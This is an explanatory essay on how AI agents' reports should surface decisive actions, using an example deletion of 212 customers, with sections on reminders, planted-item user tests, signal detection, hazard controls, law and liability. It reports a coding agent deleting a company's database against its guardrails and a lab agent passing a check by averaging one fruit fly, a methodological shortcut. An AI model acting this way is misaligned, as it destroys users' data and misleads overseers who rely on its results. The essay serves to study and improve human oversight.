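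An agent still shouldn't mention a deletion nine times. The students had instructions to read every post, so the experiment shows how repetition affects beliefs once people have taken a message in. Users can skip an agent's message, and repetition makes them more likely to. In a 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, showing a dialog more often cut to about a third the share of people who immediately noticed that its text had changed. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues contrast security warnings with advertisements, which are thought to become more effective over the first few repetitions. They cite studies in which attention to security warnings was already falling after two or three showings.

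A warning should come close to the hazard, like the one on the filing cabinet, but people pay less attention to it if it interrupts another task. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) studied security messages that interrupt people. Security Magazine reports that brain activity was substantially lower when a message interrupted a task than when participants dealt with the message by itself. The researchers then worked with Google's Chrome engineers to find better times to show such messages. A good time for a reminder is therefore after the user has finished the previous task and just before they start the action the reminder concerns.

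### A schedule for the customer file

Suppose the agent deletes the 212 customers at 5 p.m. on Thursday 5 March, and the user can restore them until 5 p.m. on 12 March. The agent should mention the deletion at the top of its report, and once more before the deadline if the user hasn't decided whether to restore them.

The second message could go out at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 11 March. That leaves the user a day and a half to look through the names or ask a colleague about them. The appointment trial supports sending a second message at all, and sending it within a few days of the deadline. It doesn't support 10 a.m. over any other hour, and its patients already meant to come. A user who never registered the deletion would be learning about it for the first time on Wednesday, so the reminder has to make sense without the report:

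> **You can restore 212 customers until 5 p.m. tomorrow.** I deleted them from the merged file last Thursday because their records had no date. They include Alder Dental, Hill Street Bakery and Marsh Printing.
>
> Restore them / Show all the names / Leave them deleted

The three names give a user who remembers the report something new to read, and they may remind the user of a customer whom "212 records" did not bring to mind. This is an inference from the research on habituation. Nobody has tested whether new details keep people reading an agent's reminders. A user who knows that the records are old test entries can choose "Leave them deleted" to stop the reminders. If the user already chose that option in the report, the agent should not send the reminder.

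If the user asks the agent on Monday to send a mailing from the merged file, the agent should remind them then instead of on Wednesday. It can ask whether to restore the customers before it sends anything. Because it will have to wait for the answer, the Wednesday reminder is unnecessary.

The reminder should look different from the agent's routine notices. If those are grey boxes in the corner of the screen, the reminder could be an email or a panel with its own layout. The experiments with Firefox warnings support this, although they tested dialogs and lasted only a few minutes. There is less reason to give every reminder a new design, as in the polymorphic warnings. Those helped people who saw about five warnings a day, and a user who gets one or two a week has more time to recover between them. A message whose design keeps changing is also harder to tell from a forgery.

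Routine messages should not mention the deletion. If the agent added "212 customers deleted, 4 days left" to every notice it sent that week, the user would learn to skip both the line and the notices. Something similar happens with the emails that websites send when someone logs in to an account. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that only 22% of participants who should have changed their password after such an email did so, and concluded that services that send one for almost every login contribute to warning fatigue.

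A rough calculation shows how much an agent could gain by warning only about decisive items. Suppose the agent delivers two reports every weekday and puts a warning box on each, even when there is nothing to decide. Its user will have seen 71 boxes, as many as the average student in the app experiment, after about seven weeks. If only one report in ten contains a decisive item, and the agent sends two messages about each and none about the rest, reaching 71 takes about eight months. The longer gaps should also give the user's attention more time to recover. It is unknown whether 71 boxes would wear down a reader of reports as much as they did the students, because the experiments were about permissions and pop-up dialogs, and reports may hold attention for longer or for less time.

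## Testing whether users registered the item

The customer-file report now has a bold line about the deletion, a way to restore the 212 customers and a reminder before the deadline. But most of the evidence for these changes comes from drug labels, browsers and phone apps, so the designer can't be sure the changes work in an agent's report. A checklist ("Is the deletion in the first sentence?") shows only that the designer followed the advice. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same problem for regulators in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests with people take more resources.

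### Planting a deletion

In a planted-item test, the designer puts a known decisive item into realistic output and watches what people do with it. For the customer file, the test has four steps:

1. Take a real report from a merge and make two versions. In one, the agent deleted 212 undated customers. In the other, it kept them. Everything else stays the same, including the length.
2. Ask participants to use the merged file for a mailing that has to reach every customer. Tell them the study is about working with an agent, but not what it measures.
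3. Record whether they restore the customers, look at the names, question the agent or send the mailing as it is.
4. Take the report away and ask what the agent did to the file, first in general and then more pointedly.

The words "every customer" give the test a right answer. Without them, a participant could read about the deletion and reasonably decide to do nothing about it.

The clean version is used to count false alarms, such as a participant holding back the mailing for no reason. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, also place true but surprising statements beside the errors (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). Both versions of the customer report could likewise mention that the agent deleted 38 of its own temporary files, which sounds alarming but is harmless.

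The planted item should be a mistake the agent could make. Ghosh and colleagues based theirs on misreadings and incomplete reasoning that an AI might produce, and avoided obvious blunders. It's better to insert the item with ordinary software than to ask the agent to lie. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes revealed the test by explaining why.

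Each participant should see very few planted items. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. If half the reports in a test are bad, participants soon learn to distrust the agent, so the first planted item is the most informative.

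The questions in the last step help explain what participants did in the third. Peh and colleagues likewise switch off the AI once a candidate has submitted their work, then ask about the work. An answer is right if it correctly describes the work, even if the work is wrong. In the customer-file test, someone who sent the mailing and can't say that any customers were missing probably never registered the deletion. Someone who describes the deletion correctly but sent the mailing anyway did register it, and the designer should ask why they went ahead. A participant who clicked "Restore" but can't say what it restored may click whatever is in bold.

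Some people will guess, so the designer should also ask the people who saw the clean report the same questions. The share of them who "remember" a deletion shows how far to trust the other group's answers.

### Consent and debriefing

This test mildly deceives participants, who don't know what it measures or that one of the agent's mistakes is staged. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative exists. It also requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data.

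Participants can still give meaningful consent if the designer tells them beforehand that the agent may make mistakes and that they will learn some details of the study only at the end. The test should use a copy of the customer file and a mailing that reaches no one, so that a missed deletion harms nobody. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands followed this principle by changing only the text of the prompt.

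Whoever runs the test should debrief participants straight after the questions. They should explain which item was planted and that many attentive people miss such things, and correct any false belief the test has created, such as that this agent habitually deletes customers. If the participants are employees, their managers should see only the group's results. Otherwise the test will assess the staff instead of the report, and they will have good reason to warn each other about it.

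### What each measure shows

Action and recall come at the end of the process. Other measures can show where the process failed, but each covers only part of it.

| Measure | What it captures | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | Whether the line reached the screen | The user may have been looking for the end |
| Gaze | Whether attention switched to the line | People can look without taking anything in |
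| Time | Whether attention lasted | A slow reader may be confused, or making tea |
| Recall | Attention and memory | People forget things they have read, and they guess |
| Comprehension questions | Understanding | The question itself points to the item |
| Action | Beliefs, motivation and behaviour | People can act by habit, or have a good reason not to act |

Gaze data are easy to misinterpret. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants made about 147 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) a minute in tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 167 where they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations a minute on the one they fixed. The overall difference is therefore weak evidence that steadier reading helps, since it probably reflected differences between people more than differences in how carefully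 they checked.

People's reports of their own reading are even less reliable. At a 2016 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) workshop on testing the notices that companies give consumers, Mariea Grubbs Hoy described a study in which 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risk information in a drug advertisement (*Putting Disclosures to the Test*, 2016). Eye tracking showed that most had not read it, because they assumed it contained nothing new or that the risk was low. High confidence is no better evidence, since most of the programmers who missed a silent defect were confident in their work.

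A click on "I have read this report" can be even weaker evidence that a user registered the item. In another study from the workshop, people who had finished an unrelated experiment had to sign a sheet about their payment and privacy rights. The sheet also told them to initial it if they wanted to hear about future paid studies. Everybody signed, but people who got the sheet at their desks were much more likely to initial it than people who got it at the payment window, where they were presumably waiting for their money. Counting signatures, like counting clicks, would have missed this difference in how well the two groups read the sheet.

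Comprehension questions should make people use the information. "Who won't receive the mailing?" tests whether they understand what the deletion means, while "How many records did the agent delete?" tests only whether they can find or remember a number. The American standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, requires at least 85% of participants to understand a symbol and no more than 5% to misunderstand it critically. A designer could apply the same limits to an agent's output. Thinking that the agent had removed only duplicates from the customer file would be a critical misunderstanding.

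### Catching more by rejecting more

Suppose that after a new warning is added, the share of bad reports that users reject rises from 66% to 86%, and the share of good reports they reject rises from 30% to 56%. The first increase doesn't by itself show that users have become better at telling good reports from bad ones, because they are now rejecting more reports of both kinds.

Signal detection theory separates that ability from general caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who supervise AI. The theory assumes that every report gives the user some impression of how suspicious it is, and that the user rejects reports above a certain threshold. Bad reports seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

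*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of bad reports rejected and *F* is the share of good ones rejected. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A user who rejects good and bad reports equally often has a *d′* of 0. With the old and new warnings, the sensitivities are

0.412 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.94 and 1.080 − 0.151 ≈ 0.93.

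Users have become more cautious but no better at telling the reports apart. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures where they set the threshold for rejecting a report. It has fallen from 0.06 to −0.62, so they now reject a report on much weaker evidence.

A red banner reading "Check this report carefully" on every report could easily have this effect. If the designer tests it only on bad reports, no false alarms can occur and the banner seems to work. In ordinary use, perhaps five reports in 100 are bad. With the banner, the user would catch 4.3 of them instead of 3.3, but would also reject about 53 good reports instead of about 29. That is roughly 25 more false alarms for each additional bad report caught. If a missed deletion is more than 25 times as bad as a needless check, the extra caution is still worthwhile, at least until users tire of the banner.

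In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked without AI, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation. The recommendations made people accept a theme on weaker evidence, lowering their criterion (*c*) by 0.19 to 0.34. Sensitivity (*d′*) and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the shift would not show up in a comparison of accuracy alone. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

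Training can raise *d′* without much change in caution. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training to spot AI-generated images raised *d′* by 0.36, with no significant change in *c*. If the user with the old warning improved by the same amount and stayed equally cautious, they would catch about 72% of bad reports and reject about 24% of good ones. Their catch rate would rise by only six points, much less than with the red banner, but they would also raise fewer false alarms.

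Testing with clean outputs can reveal that a warning lowers accuracy on them, even if it helps with bad ones. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), a standard warning raised people's accuracy from 64% to 81% when the AI's answers contained a few fabrications. When the answers contained none, accuracy was 97% with the warning and 100% without it. If the three-point loss is real, the warning lowers overall accuracy unless more than about 15% of answers contain fabrications.

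Published results are also hard to interpret when they omit the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless ones they refused. Their *d′* would be about 0.78 if they refused 3% of the harmless commands, but only about 0.18 if they refused 10%, which would mean they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

The formula gives no finite value when someone catches every bad report or raises no false alarms, because *z*(1) and *z*(0) are infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to the number of catches or false alarms and one to the number of reports of that kind. A user who catches four out of four bad reports then gets a rate of 4.5/5, or 90%, instead of 100%. With so few reports, the correction changes the result a lot, so it's better to pool many participants' responses before calculating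 *d′*. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies equally for good and bad reports. A small test can't check this, so small differences in *d′* mean little.

### How many participants

To compare two designs, the designer has to decide how small a difference would matter. Suppose the old report has a catch rate of 40% and the designer hopes for 60%. The usual targets are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size if it exists, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

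*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

which is about 97. All 97 have to see a report with the deletion. If each participant sees only one report, the false-alarm rate needs further groups who see the clean version. Smaller differences are expensive to detect, and telling 40% from 50% takes about 388 people in each group.

With 12 people in each group, the designer would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise, the rate would have to reach about 92%. Small tests can still help designers find out why people miss things. If three people out of 12 think "undated" means "outdated", the designer can change the word without waiting for a larger study. At the FTC's workshop, Susan Kleimann recommended even small tests in a local coffee shop, as long as testers remember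 how narrow the sample is.

A perfect result in a small test is also weak evidence. If all 12 participants catch the deletion, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a test needs at least 59 participants and no misses.

Any published rate should come with an interval. For the 143 dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused, the 95% interval is

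0.136 ± 1.96√(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 0.136 ± 0.021,

or about 11.5% to 15.7%. Peh and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples. Here it gives almost the same answer, 11.6% to 15.8%. If 6 out of 12 people had refused, it would run from about 25% to 75%.

These intervals cover only the luck of the draw, not the differences between a paid test and ordinary work, which could matter far more.

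### A published method for notifications

*A Model for Notification Systems Evaluation* (McCrickard, Chewar and colleagues, 2003) proposed judging notifications by how much they interrupt the user's main task, how quickly and accurately the user reacts, and how much the user understands and remembers later. The paper applied these criteria to Scope, an experimental Microsoft notification tool that showed emails, appointments and alerts as symbols on a small radar-like display.

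In Microsoft's own test, six people used Scope with nothing else to do, and they found it easy to notice new items, which pulsed for three seconds. McCrickard and colleagues had participants edit a document for two five-minute rounds while Scope ran in a corner. Participants had to click on certain urgent items, and after each round they answered questions about what else had appeared. They rated Scope's alarms as inadequate, and Scope's designers later changed how it highlighted new items.

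In both this method and the planted-item test, people do real work and then answer questions. But McCrickard and colleagues told participants in advance which items to look for and that questions would follow, so their method tests whether people can notice something they expect. An agent's user usually doesn't expect a deletion, so the planted-item test is closer to the customer file case. The older method also relies heavily on questionnaires, and its case study reports no false-alarm rate.

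It does measure how much the report slows down the main task, which the planted-item test does not. If everyone catches the deletion but takes five minutes longer over every report, many users will soon stop reading the reports. The designer should therefore compare how long participants take over the mailing with each version of the report, including the clean ones.

### After weeks of use

A single session can show whether people notice the deletion the first time they see the new report, but not whether they will still notice one after 50 harmless reports, or whether someone who means to restore the customers next week will remember to. Participants in a laboratory also tend to expect something to happen, and that expectation wears off in ordinary work.

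To measure the change, the designer could have two groups use the agent for eight weeks. The first group would receive a planted item in week one, and the second would not receive one until week eight. Because the item surprises both groups, a lower catch rate in the second would suggest that weeks of harmless reports had made them less attentive. The first group could also receive a different planted item in week eight. If they do better than the second group, the earlier item has probably made them more alert.

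People who stay for eight weeks may be more careful than those who leave, so the designer should also compare the week-eight results with the same people's week-one results. In the three-week experiment with app permissions, about a quarter of the students dropped out. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 128 people to finish with 97.

This test takes place in people's real work, so the planted deletion must not remove anything permanently. The software should preserve the deleted customers' records and stop any mailing that would leave those customers out. Participants can agree at the start to occasional unannounced checks and receive a full explanation after the eighth week. Explaining each planted item right after it appeared would teach them to look for the next one.

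An easier approach is to ask users about real events. In research that Serge Egelman presented at the FTC's workshop, 133 people used specially equipped Android phones for a month. Five or six times a week, they received a message that an app had just accessed some of their data and were asked whether they would have allowed it. An agent could similarly ask, "Did you want these customers deleted?" The answers would show how often the agent does things its users don't want, but not whether users would have noticed on their own, because they learn of the action from the question.

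The designer should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new model, even if the layout of the report stays the same. The new model might write twice as much, or put every item in bold.

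## Protecting users who will miss the warning, and who is responsible

Suppose the designer runs the planted-item test and 95% of users notice the deletion. One user in 20 still misses it, and more may miss it after weeks of harmless reports. The designer can keep improving the line that reports the deletion, or can reduce the harm that results when users miss it, which safety engineers would do first.

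### Design, guard, warn

The hierarchy of hazard control ranks the ways of dealing with a dangerous product. Laughery and Wogalter (2020) write in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* that the manufacturer should first try to remove or reduce the hazard by changing the design, and then try to keep people away from it with a guard. Warnings come last because people may not see, understand or obey them. Wogalter ranks warnings last despite having helped develop the C-HIP model and worked on better warnings since the 1980s.

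A good guard works even if nobody reads anything. Some factory presses start only when the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, so no finger can be under the piston. Car makers rely on a warning for front seats that recline almost flat. A seat belt becomes ineffective when the passenger lies back, and the owner's manual mentions this, but most people don't know it. A seat that reclined less would be safer, but customers like the feature, and it lets a tired driver park and sleep. Laughery and Wogalter describe a switch that would provide safety and keep the reclining seat by stopping anyone from driving the car while a seat is too far back.

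The EU's AI Act uses the same order for high-risk systems. *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain. Providers must also give the organisations using the system information and, where appropriate, training.

The designer of the customer-file agent has a choice at each level.

| Step | What the agent does | What can still go wrong | Cost |
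|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Leaves the 212 undated customers in the merged file | A mailing goes to old test entries | Some users have to clear out records they don't want |
| Reduce it | Moves them to a folder from which the user can restore them | A mailing leaves out real customers | Storage, and keeping personal data the company may have promised to erase |
| Guard against it | Holds the deletion until the user decides | The user approves without reading | Waiting, and one more prompt |
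| Warn | Deletes them and reports it | The user misses the line | Reading time |

The folder preserves the records, but it doesn't stop the user from sending the mailing without them. If the user sends it on Friday and finds the folder on Monday, 212 customers will not have heard about the sale. A safeguard against that would have to hold the mailing as well.

Holding an action for approval is also a weaker guard than the two switches, because it depends on the user reading the prompt. The guard is stronger if the agent has no permission to delete customers at all. But In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* points out that people can remove guards, and many users of Claude Code have removed its permission checks.

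Leaving the records alone probably takes the least of users' time here. Suppose that 1,000 people run this merge and 300 of them want the undated customers. If the agent deletes those records with a warning and 45% of the 300 restore them in time, the other 165 spend two hours each rebuilding them, or 330 hours in total. If the agent deletes nothing, the 700 people who don't want the records spend two minutes each removing them, or about 23 hours in total. With these invented figures, deleting and warning takes less time only if fewer than about 3% of users want the records.

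An agent whose job is to clear out old files has to delete things, so the folder or a delay matters more there. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the cloud provider, Railway, already delayed some deletions by 48 hours. Deletions made through the interface that programs use, however, took effect immediately, with no undo option. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to that interface. Other designers would do well to check whether the protections they built for people also apply to agents.

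The time allowed for undoing an action should depend on how long the loss takes to show. Forty-eight hours is plenty when a company's database vanishes, because its customers will probably complain within minutes. But nobody may notice that 212 customers out of 4,000 are missing until the next annual mailing, so even the seven days in the example are short.

The warning is still necessary. Laughery and Wogalter give the example of a power station, which still needs a sign even if it has a fence. If the agent moves the customers to a folder and never mentions it, the user may not know there is anything to restore.

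### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Approval prompts and reports both depend on the user being alert and knowing the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that agents gradually make users less alert and less familiar with the work.

They argue that to catch an agent's mistake, a person has to follow what the agent is doing and know the task well enough to recognise a bad step. People keep that knowledge by doing the task, which they have handed to the agent. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases it can't handle. Automation complacency adds to the problem.

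Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that is specific to AI. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which will make later users less likely to check.

Skill clearly matters, since the advanced programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved far more silent defects than the beginners. The evidence that using agents erodes skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of people who rely on AI, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how often people miss decisive information. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop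 as a risk and do not report an agent in which it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and requires the user to authorise them in the middle of a plan. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that no interface can relieve an employee's fatigue and that logs and explanations can also create misplaced trust. The green check marks in the experiment with requirements and assumptions may have created such trust.

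Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose appear in earlier sections, such as making people commit to a view before they see the agent's. Employers could also have staff regularly do the task without AI, take compulsory breaks, and rotate between supervising and other work. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. Employers could also plant known errors and give staff who miss them a break or more training, although the researchers warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them, and a firm where one person handles all the mailings can't rotate staff.

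### Four conditions and a fruit fly

A user can be alert and skilled and still be unable to supervise an agent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. In the customer-file example, the user knows that agents sometimes delete incomplete records.
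- Observation: the user can see and interpret what the agent did, including the deletion and the reason for it.
- Control: the user can set limits in advance, such as "never remove a customer".
- Intervention: the user can stop or reverse the deletion in time.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. As Passi and Singh put it, a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. They found that builders tend to provide intervention and some control but neglect knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. In one case they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

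Some of the fieldwork for the report took place in a computational biology laboratory whose members test agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. One task used recordings of fruit flies moving while a small light switched on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging the speed for each fly and then across the group.

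The agent passed because its final figures were within the permitted margin of error. The researchers found out only when they reviewed its steps that it had used one fly to represent all the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

In an invented example, five flies speed up by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units when the light comes on. The average is 5, which is also the third fly's figure, so an agent that used only that fly would report the right number. An agent that used only the first fly would report 2. With the next set of recordings, using a single fly instead of the average could give a badly wrong answer.

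Another task was to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the front left and right legs on one graph, because they should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. This check takes seconds and catches serious errors, but not all of them. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

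Counting the customers before and after the merge is a similarly quick check. It would reveal that 212 are missing, but not that the agent had combined two different people called J. Smith and left a real duplicate unmerged.

These cases show how oversight can fail but don't measure how often it does. They come from researchers who set out to test agents and had more time and expertise than most users. The two critiques are not independent, because Passi co-wrote both. Passi also co-wrote the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues that interviewed developers.

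### Leaving the checking to software

Software could supervise agents in place of people. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. This is a strong argument for using software to check commands that are dangerous whatever the user intended, and asking people to approve hundreds of them looks hard to defend.

But automated checks also miss problems, including ones their designers didn't anticipate. Anthropic's check missed some of the dangerous commands. The laboratory's own pass mark compared only the final numbers, so it let through an analysis based on a single fly.

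Software also can't determine what a user would have wanted if the user has never said. It can establish that 212 customers are missing and that the request didn't mention removing anyone, but not whether Hill Street Bakery is a loyal customer whose date went missing years ago or a made-up test entry. With access to last month's invoices it could make a good guess, and some decisions that now need a person probably won't in future. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, as a supplement to human review. That division seems right, provided the software passes only the few questions it can't answer to a person.

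### What counts as a noticeable warning in law

American regulators and courts have had to decide when a company may assume that people saw a text. The FTC requires certain disclosures in advertising to be "clear and conspicuous". The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define this as "difficult to miss" and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A disclosure should stand out through its size, contrast, location and other features, and online it should be unavoidable.

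The examples in the guides are strict. A disclosure fails if an influencer's paid endorsement is visible at once but readers have to click "more" to learn about the payment. It also fails if it is small white text that appears on a light background for five seconds, or if it is clear on a computer but not on a phone. By this standard, an agent could not announce a successful merge at the top of its report and put the deletion behind a link. Item 14 of the original report would probably fail as well, since anyone who stops at item 13 misses it.

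The guides cover endorsements, not agents' reports, so designers can use them as a yardstick but aren't bound by them. Guidance on online advertising from the FTC (2013) covers placement, prominence, distractions, repetition and plain language, much the same concerns as research on warnings. Elsewhere the FTC tells marketers that consumers don't have to hunt for a clear and conspicuous disclosure.

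In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied a similar standard to two web pages. Stephanie Hernandez and Erica Russell had used websites that offered free samples and gift cards. They later sued over unwanted marketing calls and text messages. The companies argued that both women had agreed to arbitration, which would have kept the dispute out of court.

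The supposed agreement was behind a link. Each page had a large green "continue" button, and above it two lines of tiny grey text that began "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions which includes mandatory arbitration". Unless a company can show that a user actually knew about the terms, the court said, it needs to have given reasonably conspicuous notice, and the user must have done something that unambiguously showed agreement. The companies failed on both counts, because of these features of the pages:

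- The notice was much smaller than the text around it and barely legible, and the rest of the design drew attention away from it.
- The links had underlining but were the same grey as the rest of the sentence, instead of a contrasting colour such as blue.
- Nothing told users that clicking "continue" meant accepting the terms.

The court held that the notice's closeness to the button was not enough on its own. It also said that website owners are responsible for making users aware, because they have complete control over the design of their sites.

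According to the Ninth Circuit, courts routinely enforce agreements when users have had to tick a box marked "I agree". But the experiment with the payment sheet suggested that people tick boxes and sign forms without taking them in. A design can therefore satisfy a court and still leave most users unaware of what they agreed to. If a court treated an approval prompt like a tick box, it might hold a user responsible for a deletion they had approved by habit.

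### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated version, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. These people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system.

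Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. The students in the app experiment knew which permissions were off limits and accepted many of them anyway. Article 14 requires more than awareness, which a provider might try to create with a sentence in the manual. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively, with the help of suitable interface tools. A 900-word report that makes the decisive item easy to miss is hard to reconcile with that requirement, but the article sets no catch rate that would determine whether the report complies.

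These rules do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several obligations. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Merging customer records for a mailing is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 probably won't help the user in the example even after those dates.

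### Whose fault is a missed line?

The provider of the customer-file agent has a reasonable defence. The user agreed to review the output, and the report disclosed the deletion accurately. Only the user could know whether the undated customers were real. The user could also have written "don't remove anyone" in the request.

The user can reply that the provider chose a 900-word report and put the deletion in item 14. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent should not do, and trying to foresee every mistake could take as much work as merging the files by hand. The biologists in Passi and Singh's fieldwork argued over how detailed to make the instructions for their tests. Short instructions left the agent to fill in the method, while long ones came close to doing the work for it.

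The reasoning in *Berman* partly favours the user, since the provider, like the website owner, was best placed to fix what the user saw. But a provider has less control over an agent's report than a company has over a fixed web page, because the model may word each report differently and the user or an employer may have changed the settings. *Berman* was also about whether a contract existed, not about who pays for lost records.

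Passi and Singh worry that users will become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. They quote OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" when it announced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025. That assurance also implies that the user is to blame when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh want builders and employers to share the responsibility. Employers should give the people who supervise agents the time, training and authority to stop them. Before adopting an agent, employers should also make sure they will have access to the records of any incident.

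The PocketOS deletion shows that several parties can be involved. The agent belonged to Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. PocketOS's founder accused Cursor of making false claims about its safeguards, but mostly criticized Railway, whose systems carried out the deletion. These are one party's public accusations, not a court's findings. *Berman*, the FTC's guides and Article 14 don't settle who must pay when a user misses a line in an agent's report.

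It seems fair to assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the loss most easily. If the agent deleted customers without asking and mentioned it in item 14 of its report, the provider is mainly responsible. If the agent asked a clear question and the user clicked "Delete them" without reading it, the user bears more of the blame, though less if this was the fiftieth prompt of the morning. If an employer expected the user to get through 40 reports an hour, the employer bears much of the blame.

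A planted-item test would make such arguments more concrete. If a provider knows that 60% of its users miss item 14, it can hardly claim that a careful user would have seen it. A provider worried about being held responsible therefore has a reason not to run the test, which is one argument for having someone else run it.
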